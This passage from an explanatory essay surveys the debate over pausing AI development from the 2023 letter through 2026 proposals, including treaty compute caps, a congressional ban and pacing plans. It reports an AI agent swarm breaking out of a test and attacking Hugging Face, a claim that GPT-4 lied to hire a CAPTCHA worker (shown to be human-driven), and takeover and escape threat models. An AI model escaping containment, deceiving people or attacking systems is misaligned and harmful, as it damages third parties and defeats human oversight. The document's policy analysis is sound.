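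LeCun presented safety as an engineering problem. He compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one. He said developers would start with systems much less intelligent than people, test them in isolation and improve them step by step. If safe AI proved impossible, he said, "we're just not going to build it". He also argued that malicious users would face better-funded opponents with more powerful AI. A week earlier he had told reporters in Paris that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*).

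In the Hub interview, though, LeCun called language models of the ChatGPT type "intrinsically unsafe". He was not worried, because he believed simply making them bigger would never produce human-level intelligence, and he had a safer design in mind. He admitted he had not built it and did not know whether it worked. By his own account, larger language models would be dangerous if they did reach human-level intelligence, so he disagreed with Bengio less than his tone suggested. He also saw no existential threat because he thought engineers would solve the safety problem, whereas Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that someone would solve it.

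Melanie Mitchell went further than LeCun. She had already opposed Stuart Russell on a similar resolution in Munk Debates' *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks* (2021). She mainly argued that AI systems have no agency or desires, and that people read minds into them because they use language. Her example was a New York Times report that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and had lied to him. When she looked into it, she found that GPT-4 could not access the web. A person had typed everything in and suggested using a worker from TaskRabbit.

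She thought malicious use was the only plausible route to disaster, and trusted society's many layers of institutions and technology to limit the damage. She also rejected the idea of a machine that surpasses people in every respect but lacks the common sense to see what they want, according to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automatic summary of the recording. The usual answer is that such a machine might understand what people want and still not act on it. The GPT-4 CAPTCHA example is good evidence of careless reporting, but it concerns a single model from 2023, and the resolution was about AI research in general.

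Before the debate, 67% of the audience voted for the resolution and 33% against, and 92% were willing to change their minds. Accounts of the final vote differ. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, found 61% to 39% at the end of the video, a shift of six points. The organisers later posted a tally of 64% to 36%, which a commenter on his article copied, along with a "4% gain" for LeCun and Melanie Mitchell. Global Nerdy also gives 4%. The organisers' page now shows a 3% swing and a win for the same side. Rounding could explain the difference between 3% and 4%, since a fall from 67.4% to 63.6% is three points if the percentages are rounded before subtracting and four if the result is rounded afterwards.

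Any of these figures would be weak evidence. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the final votes by email. Von Wendt, who openly favoured Tegmark and Bengio, could not find out how many people replied. Even a random sample of 1,000 replies would have a margin of error of about three points, and people who answer an email after a debate are not a random sample. Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but a net swing cannot show this, because switches in opposite directions cancel out.

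LeCun and Melanie Mitchell won the debate because the vote moved toward their side, but nearly two-thirds of those who voted still thought AI research was an existential threat. The resolution set no date and proposed no policy, so someone could have voted for it and opposed the pause, or the reverse.

### The objections since 2023

LeCun bet in the Hub interview that language models of the current type would disappear within five years. The bet runs until June 2028, and in late 2026 the industry still relies on them. The French business site Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still did not think such models could lead to human-level intelligence. Winning the bet would support his forecast about the technology but would not show whether the replacement was safe.

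LeCun's claim that self-improving machines were nowhere near has held up less well. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a recurring pause before developers use new models to train their successors, which makes sense only if models already do much of this work or soon will. LeCun might reasonably reply that the proposal doesn't show models can do it without people.

LeCun was confident that developers would simply not build unsafe AI, and the evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next model shows that a company can hold back. But Amodei and the AI company staff who called for a slowdown in July also wanted the government to step in, and they would have had little reason to ask for that if they expected every developer to stop in time. Melanie Mitchell warned in 2023 that it is "great marketing" to call one's product powerful enough to destroy humanity, and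 companies still have that motive. It explains speeches better than it explains a company delaying its own product, although six weeks is a short delay.

Critics who focused on present harms got some things right that the signatories missed. Narayanan and Kapoor had doubted that AI would cause a flood of propaganda. In 2024 they examined 78 election deepfakes and concluded that political misinformation "is not an AI problem", in an article listed in Kapoor's *Public Writing*. However, they were testing their own claim, and they looked only at elections. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* does count deepfake pornography among AI's harms, along with wrongful arrests, surveillance and housing discrimination. None of these harms requires a model more powerful than GPT-4.

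Their warning about hacked assistants also looks prescient. In the panel discussion covered by Digital Watch's *Dilemmas around Ethics in AI*, Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, explained how AI agents built into operating systems threaten privacy and security. The threat comes from the access companies give an agent to a person's messages and files, so a limit on training compute would not address it.

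Narayanan and Kapoor have come to share much of LeCun's scepticism. They doubt that future AI will have the ability or the motivation to seize power, according to Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*. They would defend the likely targets, for example by regulating laboratories that synthesize viruses and keeping power plants off the internet, rather than limit what models can do. These defences would be worth having even if Tegmark is right about superintelligence, and they do not depend on knowing which model an attacker used.

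Bengio is now working on a remedy for the danger he warned about. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit for AI safety and reliability, where he is developing what he calls "scientist AI", according to Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence*. He and LeCun still disagree about how large the danger is, but both have concluded that making AI safe means building something different from today's chatbots.

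On the panel with Whittaker, Tegmark argued for binding safety standards and the equivalent of clinical trials before companies deploy AI, as in other industries. This is close to the product regulation that LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor wanted in 2023. The remaining dispute is over training. A regulator who waits for a finished product can deal with a faulty medical chatbot, but would be too late for a system that could become dangerous inside the laboratory.

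## Could a pause have worked, and was six months enough?

Someone could share Tegmark's fears about training and still think the pause was a bad plan. Critics raised practical objections: nobody had agreed how to measure a model's power, nobody could enforce a halt, rivals would carry on, computing power would accumulate during the pause, and safety researchers would have no stronger models to study. The fullest versions of these objections appeared in September 2023, in a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good. The forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* lists the posts. Almost all the participants thought AI could be very dangerous, but hardly any defended a plain six-month halt.

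In *What's in a Pause?* (2023), David Manheim wanted governments to be able to ban dangerous models but could not support any of the concrete pause proposals at the time. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a moratorium would make a catastrophe more likely.

### Measuring a model's power

The signatories had left "more powerful than GPT-4" undefined, and Sam Altman gave a further reason to doubt that such a limit would work. He said at an MIT event in April that the era of "giant, giant models" was probably ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways, according to BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023). This counts against a limit on size more than against a limit on compute, because training a small model on more text can use as much computing power as training a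 larger one.

Altman agreed with parts of the letter, as Newsio's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders* (2023) reported. His main complaint was that it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023). He said the signatories had left out the safety problems of what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. The company had just announced plugins, which let the model compile code and take actions on a user's behalf. Plugins can make a model more dangerous without further training, so a pause on training would not have covered them. Altman's criticism was fair, though his own company was releasing the plugins.

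Belrose expected laboratories to exploit the definition legally, for instance by building models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 that used them more efficiently. Supporters could answer that a crude line is good enough for six months. Lukas Gloor, commenting on Manheim's post, argued for regulating compute because it can be measured, two developers cannot use the same chips at once, and governments can restrict access to it. He conceded that none of this applies to software, which he thought mattered more to the pace of progress.

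The faster training methods improve, the sooner a compute limit goes out of date. Suppose improvements halve the compute needed for a given result every nine months. After six months, a developer who stayed within GPT-4's compute could train a model that would originally have taken about 1.6 times as much compute, and after five years, one that would have taken about 100 times as much. A fixed limit on compute would therefore have suited a short pause much better than an indefinite one.

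### Enforcing the halt

Andrew Ng thought there was no realistic way to carry out the moratorium unless governments enforced it, and he disliked that idea even more. Kahn quoted him as saying it would be "anti-competitive", "a terrible precedent" and "awful innovation policy" for governments to pause technologies they do not understand.

The objection that a pause would be anti-competitive is the weakest of these, because a limit at GPT-4's level would have held back the market leader and left everyone else free to catch up. The worry about precedent is better founded, since a government that halts one kind of software because of a forecast may well do so again. Manheim replied that allowing unrestricted development is also a decision, and that governments should have to justify it just as they would a ban. He added that some AI models, such as those that break treaty obligations on weapons,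 were already illegal in certain countries, but that these rules achieved nothing because nobody could enforce them.

Manheim agreed with Ng on feasibility. He wrote that nobody could monitor an immediate, temporary pause, much less enforce it, even if most of the parties agreed to it. A voluntary pause might send a valuable signal, but he suspected that companies would treat it as a smokescreen and "keep doing everything and delay releases slightly". A moratorium would also have come late, because a legislature that began work on a bill in April 2023 would have had to move quickly to pass it before the six months were over.

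Supporters can reply that a training run on GPT-4's scale was hard to hide, because many employees would have known about it and one of them might have told a journalist. The risk of a leak is a much weaker check than inspection, and it works only where employees can speak safely. But it might have deterred a company that cared about its reputation from breaking a six-month pause.

### The race between developers

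An example with invented numbers shows why verification matters so much. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to pause or race. A higher number is a better result for the developer.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it fits Tegmark's remark that no player can pause alone.

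Suppose that inspectors visit both developers and catch secret training with probability *p*. If they catch A, B starts racing too, and A gets 1 instead of 4. Cheating is then worth an average of 4 − 3*p* to A, and pausing is worth 3, so A prefers to pause if *p* is above one third, which does not require very good inspectors. But A must also believe that B will pause, because if A expects B to race, A still does better by racing. Inspection can therefore sustain a joint pause but cannot start one. A government could start one with penalties. If every developer that raced were certain to lose 2 points, each would prefer to pause whatever the other did.

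These results depend heavily on how much a developer gains by winning alone. If the prize were 10 instead of 4, inspectors would have to catch cheating more than 78% of the time. The prize might instead be only 2, because the winner would probably build something nobody could control. Each developer would then want to pause if it was sure the other would too, and inspectors would only have to provide that assurance. Tegmark had this case in mind when he called the contest a "suicide race". The example also assumes that B learns of the cheating in time to catch up. If inspectors discovered it after five months, A would keep much of its lead.

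### China

Belrose argued that any pause governments were likely to adopt would leave some countries out. Each country could gain enormous economic and military advantages by refusing to sign, or by signing and continuing in secret. The Chinese public was also among the most optimistic about AI. Supporters of a pause sometimes pointed to the ban on chemical weapons, but Belrose thought that general AI would be far more useful to a state, and expected governments to rush to build it, as the major powers had with the atomic bomb. Belrose also predicted that the researchers least concerned about safety would join laboratories in countries that had not paused, and that illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries would rent computing power abroad.

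The signatories asked for a pause by "all key actors", and supporters complained that critics kept attacking a different proposal. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the supporter keeps suggesting a bilateral agreement with China that both sides could enforce, and the opponent keeps answering that America cannot pause unilaterally. The complaint is justified, but it does not show that China would have agreed. One signatory, Yi Zeng, was a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but he could not commit his government to anything.

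Manheim agreed with critics that unilateral halts would mostly help the least responsible developers. He wanted every country to pass a law at once that, from 2025, would ban training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 without review by an international body with the power to refuse. The delay would give governments time to set up the body. In the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose replied that the delay would change nothing because too few countries would join, and supporters would have to choose between a pause that left out important countries and no pause at all.

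This objection is weaker against a pause of only six months. A Chinese developer could have kept training, but it would have had to match GPT-4 before overtaking it. By the estimate the Future of Life Institute used, GPT-4 had taken about eight times the compute of the next-largest model. Tegmark's claim that six months would not decide the contest was therefore reasonable in 2023, but it would be much harder to defend for a pause of several years.

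### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is computing power that builds up unused during a pause and allows a sudden jump in AI capability when the pause ends. Belrose noted that most proposals for a pause, including the letter, did not cover hardware research. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy in GPUs, the chips used for training, doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, better chips alone would make AI systems run 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately train far stronger models. Belrose thought almost all of the catastrophic risk from badly aligned AI came from such jumps, because people would have little time to notice and correct a fault.

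The longer a pause lasts, the larger the jump in compute that could follow it. Suppose the largest feasible training run keeps growing fivefold a year during the pause. When a six-month halt ended, a developer could start a run with about 2.2 times (the square root of five) as much compute as was feasible when the halt began. After a three-year halt, it could use 125 times as much.

The calculation assumes that growth continues during the pause, which is doubtful. At the rate Belrose gives, better chips add only about a third more computing power per dollar each year, so most of a fivefold increase has to come from companies spending more or training for longer. A company that is not allowed to train larger models may well buy fewer chips. If spending stayed flat and only the chips improved, six months would add about 15% to computing power. Better training methods would make the jump larger.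 If they kept halving the compute needed for a given result every nine months during the pause, and computing power grew as the calculation assumes, the jump would be equivalent to about 3.5 times.

Even a 2.2-fold jump is small compared with the eightfold gap between GPT-4 and the next-largest model. Belrose also pointed out that returns to training compute diminish fairly sharply, which makes a small overhang less worrying. Developers would have reached the same amount of compute by the same date without a pause. A pause removes the models they would have trained and learned from along the way, but a six-month pause might have removed only one or none. The overhang is therefore a weak objection to the pause the letter requested, though it is a serious objection to a ten-year pause.

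Supporters of a long pause have two ways to reduce the problem. The first is for governments to lift the limits gradually. A commenter who argued with Belrose agreed that removing them all at once would make a sudden jump more likely, but Belrose doubted that governments would manage a careful phase-out. The second is to stop building more AI hardware. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described an ideal global pause that would halt this as well as work on more capable models. Halting hardware production would prevent most of the overhang, but it would be much harder to win political support for, since people also use GPUs for consumer electronics and scientific research.

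### Whether safety research needs stronger models

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers or users intend. Belrose argued that researchers make progress on it as other engineers do, by testing systems and fixing what goes wrong. A pause would limit researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought they could already align quite well. Users could trick GPT-4 into giving harmful answers, but Belrose considered this a separate problem of robustness, since even well-meaning people can be manipulated.

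Belrose also expected a pause to bring back the conditions safety researchers faced before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, when they had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on and worked mostly on theory. Belrose thought much of that theory, including Stuart Russell's, had aged badly. The comparison is strained, because researchers in a 2023 pause would have had GPT-4 to study, and most of them had only just got access to it.

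The deeper disagreement is about how far to trust the methods developers already use. Developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. Belrose expected training to remove any secret plan to kill people, because such a plan would not help a model earn good ratings. A commenter objected that researchers could not yet tell a model that would behave well in any reasonable setting from one that had learned to behave well only in the settings it was trained in. Belrose accepted that the open question was whether good behaviour carries over to new situations.

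Stronger models might help answer that question, but if the answer is no, they are also the models most likely to do harm. Researchers could still have learned a great deal from GPT-4 in 2023, so a six-month delay probably wouldn't have slowed their research much.

### The demand for an indefinite halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had warned about superintelligence for many years, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), which TIME published a week after the letter's date, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted a ceiling on training compute that would fall over the years as methods improved. He wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike,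 and to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to reduce the risk of large training runs.

Yudkowsky believed that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone before developers could correct it. If he was right, six months of writing safety protocols would have made almost no difference. Belrose agreed that a system nobody can correct would be extremely dangerous, but expected each generation of models to be only modestly stronger than the last, so that developers could use well-tested models to help align new ones. They disagreed mainly about how suddenly AI would advance.

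In principle, Yudkowsky's plan avoids the problems of rivals and overhang because the halt covers every country and does not end, but it is far harder to enforce. At the rate of hardware progress that Belrose cites, a forbidden training run would cost a sixteenth as much after ten years, even if training methods did not improve, so inspectors would have to track smaller and smaller groups of chips. Belrose feared that a world government strong enough to do this might become a permanent tyranny, and that countries inside the ban might go to war with countries outside it.

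Temporary halts on other technologies have ended in different ways. Biologists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA research, whereas Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 became part of a permanent phase-out. The Future of Life Institute listed human cloning, human germline modification, eugenics and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, as technologies that society had paused. None of them offered companies profits on the scale that AI does, so they are weak evidence that an AI pause would last.

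Karnofsky's position was between Yudkowsky's and Belrose's. If it had been up to him, he would have paused AI development worldwide immediately, and he thought even decades might not be enough time to prepare. But he was unsure about the partial pauses that governments might adopt. In *We're Not Ready* he warned that badly designed rules could work as an honour system, under which cautious people leave AI development and the less cautious race ahead.

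Six months might have been enough for companies and outside experts to draft the shared safety protocols. It was far too short to set up the international body Manheim had in mind or to make the scientific breakthroughs Karnofsky thought necessary. Manheim called such a pause neither necessary nor sufficient, but he said the idea had made stronger policies easier to discuss. The pause may also have been proposed too early. If companies will accept only one short pause, safety researchers would learn more from it later, when they have more capable models to study. Some later proposals replaced the fixed term with conditions for ending the pause.

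### What happened

No laboratory announced the pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. On the day the first signatures became known, an Anthropic spokesperson told Kahn that it was "helpful that people are beginning to debate different approaches" to safety, and referred him to an older blog post.

OpenAI came close to doing part of what the signatories wanted without agreeing to it. An earlier version of the letter had claimed that the company was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," Altman said at MIT, SiliconANGLE reported. On 16 May he told a Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans to start within the next six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). That period would have outlasted the pause. But Altman did not commit to those plans, nobody verified them, and he gave no sign that OpenAI would pause its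 work on other models. Meanwhile, Google was developing Gemini, which The Decoder expected to become the company's most powerful system later that year. A pause might therefore have affected Google more than OpenAI.

If no rival released a clearly stronger model for some months after GPT-4, that would not show that a pause works, because releases lag behind training. Altman said OpenAI waited six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it. A company could therefore have trained a stronger model throughout the months when the signatories wanted everyone to stop, and released it only afterwards.

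OpenAI's head start could also have delayed its rivals. If GPT-4 took eight times the compute of the next-largest model, a rival whose largest training run grew fivefold a year would need about 15 months to catch up. By Altman's account, GPT-4 finished training around September 2022, so a rival that far behind then would not have caught up until around the end of 2023, even without a pause. The events of 2023 cannot show that a pause would have failed either, because nobody tried one.

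## What kinds of pause or prohibition have been proposed since?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the best-known statement to follow the pause letter, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed it, although none of them had backed the pause. The statement did not call for a pause or any other specific measure, so they could agree with it and keep training larger models, as their companies did.

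The obvious objection to the statement is that it binds nobody, because it sets a priority without attaching a policy. Its defenders can answer that it was meant only to make extinction harder to dismiss as a worry of outsiders, which it did once the heads of the leading laboratories had signed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the statement as evidence of a broad consensus that badly aligned AI could be catastrophic. It is weak evidence of that, because the signatories selected themselves. The paper also cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Neither the statement nor the survey shows how many of these people would support a halt.

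### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute again asked for a halt, this time to a technology that did not yet exist. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". The ban would still let developers train models far more powerful than GPT-4, provided they stopped short of superintelligence.

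The early signatories included Prince Harry and Meghan, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute later counted over 71,000 signatures, more than twice as many as the pause letter had collected.

Critics can ask how a government could prohibit something that nobody has built and nobody can define. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that computers have beaten people at particular tasks for decades. A regulator would therefore have to decide when improvements across many tasks amount to a prohibited system. Under the institute's definition, a system that failed at something a child can do might not count as superintelligence, even if it was far better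 than any person at programming, biology and persuasion, and dangerous for that reason. Supporters can reasonably answer that lawmakers can set the limit well short of what they fear, at something measurable such as very large training runs, and accept that they will forbid some harmless models too, but the statement contains no such limit.

The signatories also did not say who would decide whether a scientific consensus exists, whose opinion counts, or how many scientists must agree. LeCun and Bengio have disagreed about the danger since 2023, and either could deny that a consensus exists. Legislatures deal with a similar problem in medicine by having one agency decide whether a drug may be sold. That could work for superintelligence, but the regulator's approval would then replace consensus as the condition. The regulator would also have worse evidence than a drug regulator, which can rely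 on trials with volunteers. Nobody could build a superintelligence to test under the prohibition, so scientists would have to argue from weaker systems.

Public buy-in is easier to measure, although the signatories did not choose a measure. The institute published a poll with the statement. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reports that 64% agreed and 5% supported the status quo, which leaves about 31% who did neither. If the figures are roughly right, the public had not bought in to superintelligence in 2025. But people can agree with a pollster without giving anything up, so the answers are weak evidence of how many would accept the inspections and lost products that a real ban might involve.

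### The prohibition as a treaty

Scher and his colleagues, who work at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement to show what such a ban could look like. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its executive council, which could later admit other powers. The coalition would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller ones alone. People could keep using existing models.

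The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. Scher and colleagues prefer to risk setting the limit too low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they think a limit set too high could be disastrous.

Their enforcement method is to track AI chips. Governments would find existing chips through supply-chain records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and follow new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a standard Nvidia training chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access to these facilities, and tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later take over some of their work.

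An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and perhaps half that in a real training run. At the lower rate, a permitted cluster of sixteen would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold for monitoring, and about four years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold for prohibition. A company with one such cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily, but it could not train a forbidden model in any useful time unless it secretly combined many clusters.

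Better training methods would weaken this cap, as they would any limit on compute, so the draft would also restrict research into them and use interviews and whistleblowers to catch violations. The research restriction seems the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can count chips in a building, but a few researchers can develop an idea on a small computer and publish it anonymously. Scher and colleagues concede that advances in methods could make the agreement less effective.

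They also acknowledge its drawbacks. Countries would give up some benefits of AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and some governments might abuse the new powers. The halt could last for decades. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable, so a reader who puts the chance at one in a million would have little reason to agree. They admit that the political will does not exist, but argue that governments should have a text ready in case their leaders become alarmed. They propose building up to the full agreement in stages.

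### A bill in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a conditional pause on other advanced AI. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the cap in the draft treaty, and a new secretary of artificial intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until the secretary's department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules.

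Someone has the authority to decide whether this condition has been met, which is not true of scientific consensus, but politicians could manipulate the outcome. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it by rushing through weak rules.

The bill's definition of superintelligence is also much broader than the Future of Life Institute's. It covers AI that surpasses people in *most* fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. A model could meet the first test years before it outperformed everyone at essentially everything. The second test bans a capability, so a company could violate it with a model that had never harmed anyone. The definition's vagueness is a serious fault because people who recklessly violate certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

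Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the current path (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Cappelletti wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

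Opponents of the bill argue that it would slow American companies while others carried on. Scher and colleagues, who want a much stricter halt, lend this some support. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Supporters of the bill can reply that six months without American companies pushing ahead might be worth having, or that export controls on chips would lengthen the lead, but neither reply works for a permanent ban.

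The Trump administration has taken the opposite course in Executive Order 14409, which rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out compulsory licences for new models, though it includes some national security measures. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, the politics may shift in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, wants her party to put the pause and the ban at the top of its agenda on the first day. Sanders called AI a national emergency in a December speech, and TechRadar reports that he will reintroduce the bill in January. Even if Congress passed the bill, Trump could veto it.

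### From stopping to pacing

More than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026. They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that they wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. Some headlines nonetheless presented the letter as a call for a slowdown. The signatories made the request because companies believed they could be close to automating AI research.

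OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. That is a remarkable change from 2023, but it may show how little the letter demanded, since a company can support research into ways of slowing AI development without slowing down itself. Still, the signatories had a good reason to start with research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, and the tools from this research would let each company check on the others, though they would not make any of them decide to slow down.

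In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. One was that since about that summer AI had been speeding up its own development, the loop I. J. Good had described, known as recursive self-improvement. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

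His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic adopted this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
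3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of verifying compliance.

The evaluators resemble the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Amodei said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

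Support from the rest of the industry was quick but shallow. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised to admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither had endorsed the whole plan. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not address Amodei's main concern, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

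In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepted that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to the proposal's source, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader gains if everyone agrees to slow down while it is ahead, and standards written by the largest companies may favour them. The best reply is that Amodei wanted outsiders to inspect his own company too, and wanted governments to require the same of its rivals. Whether pacing protects incumbents depends mostly on how the rules are written. A rule that applies only to models that push the frontier forward holds back the leader first, while a costly licence for every developer would keep newcomers out.

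Governments objected on different grounds. Trump refused to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American hegemony. The charge had some basis, since Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He believes export controls would protect the American lead and so make it safe to slow down, but the controls also give China less reason to trust an American offer to coordinate.

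### The proposals of November 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the outline's five principles. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally, and before they release it. Government-approved auditors would test models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. Officials could block a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor, but only after a large gain in capability. The regulator could extend this wait, which Amodei calls a speed limit.

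Anthropic is trying out a wait of 14 days, during which it may still use the model for security and safety research. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed Reuters' observation that this is far shorter than the period Amodei wants in law. If AI became so good at research that each generation needed only 30 days of work, a company could complete about eight generations a year with a 14-day wait and about three with a 90-day wait. Even if the work took no time, the 90-day wait would allow only four. But a company might avoid the limit by dividing one large improvement into several, each too small to trigger the wait.

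In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), Mowshowitz supported much of the outline but doubted that it would constrain companies. They could write risk reports that satisfied the law and revealed little, and evaluators were not getting the full access that the laboratories had promised, because the laboratories had trade secrets to protect. He also wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. The question matters because a worldwide pause would remove only the first of Amodei's three reasons against pausing: authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely.

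On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They argued that people could lose control of even a well-aligned system if it far exceeded their understanding. The limits would rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that "We would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender control of the future (quoted in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

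OpenAI wants to base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. The company calls perplexity the closest thing it has to a model's IQ, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). For the first threshold, developers would have to show they could reliably monitor what a model does.

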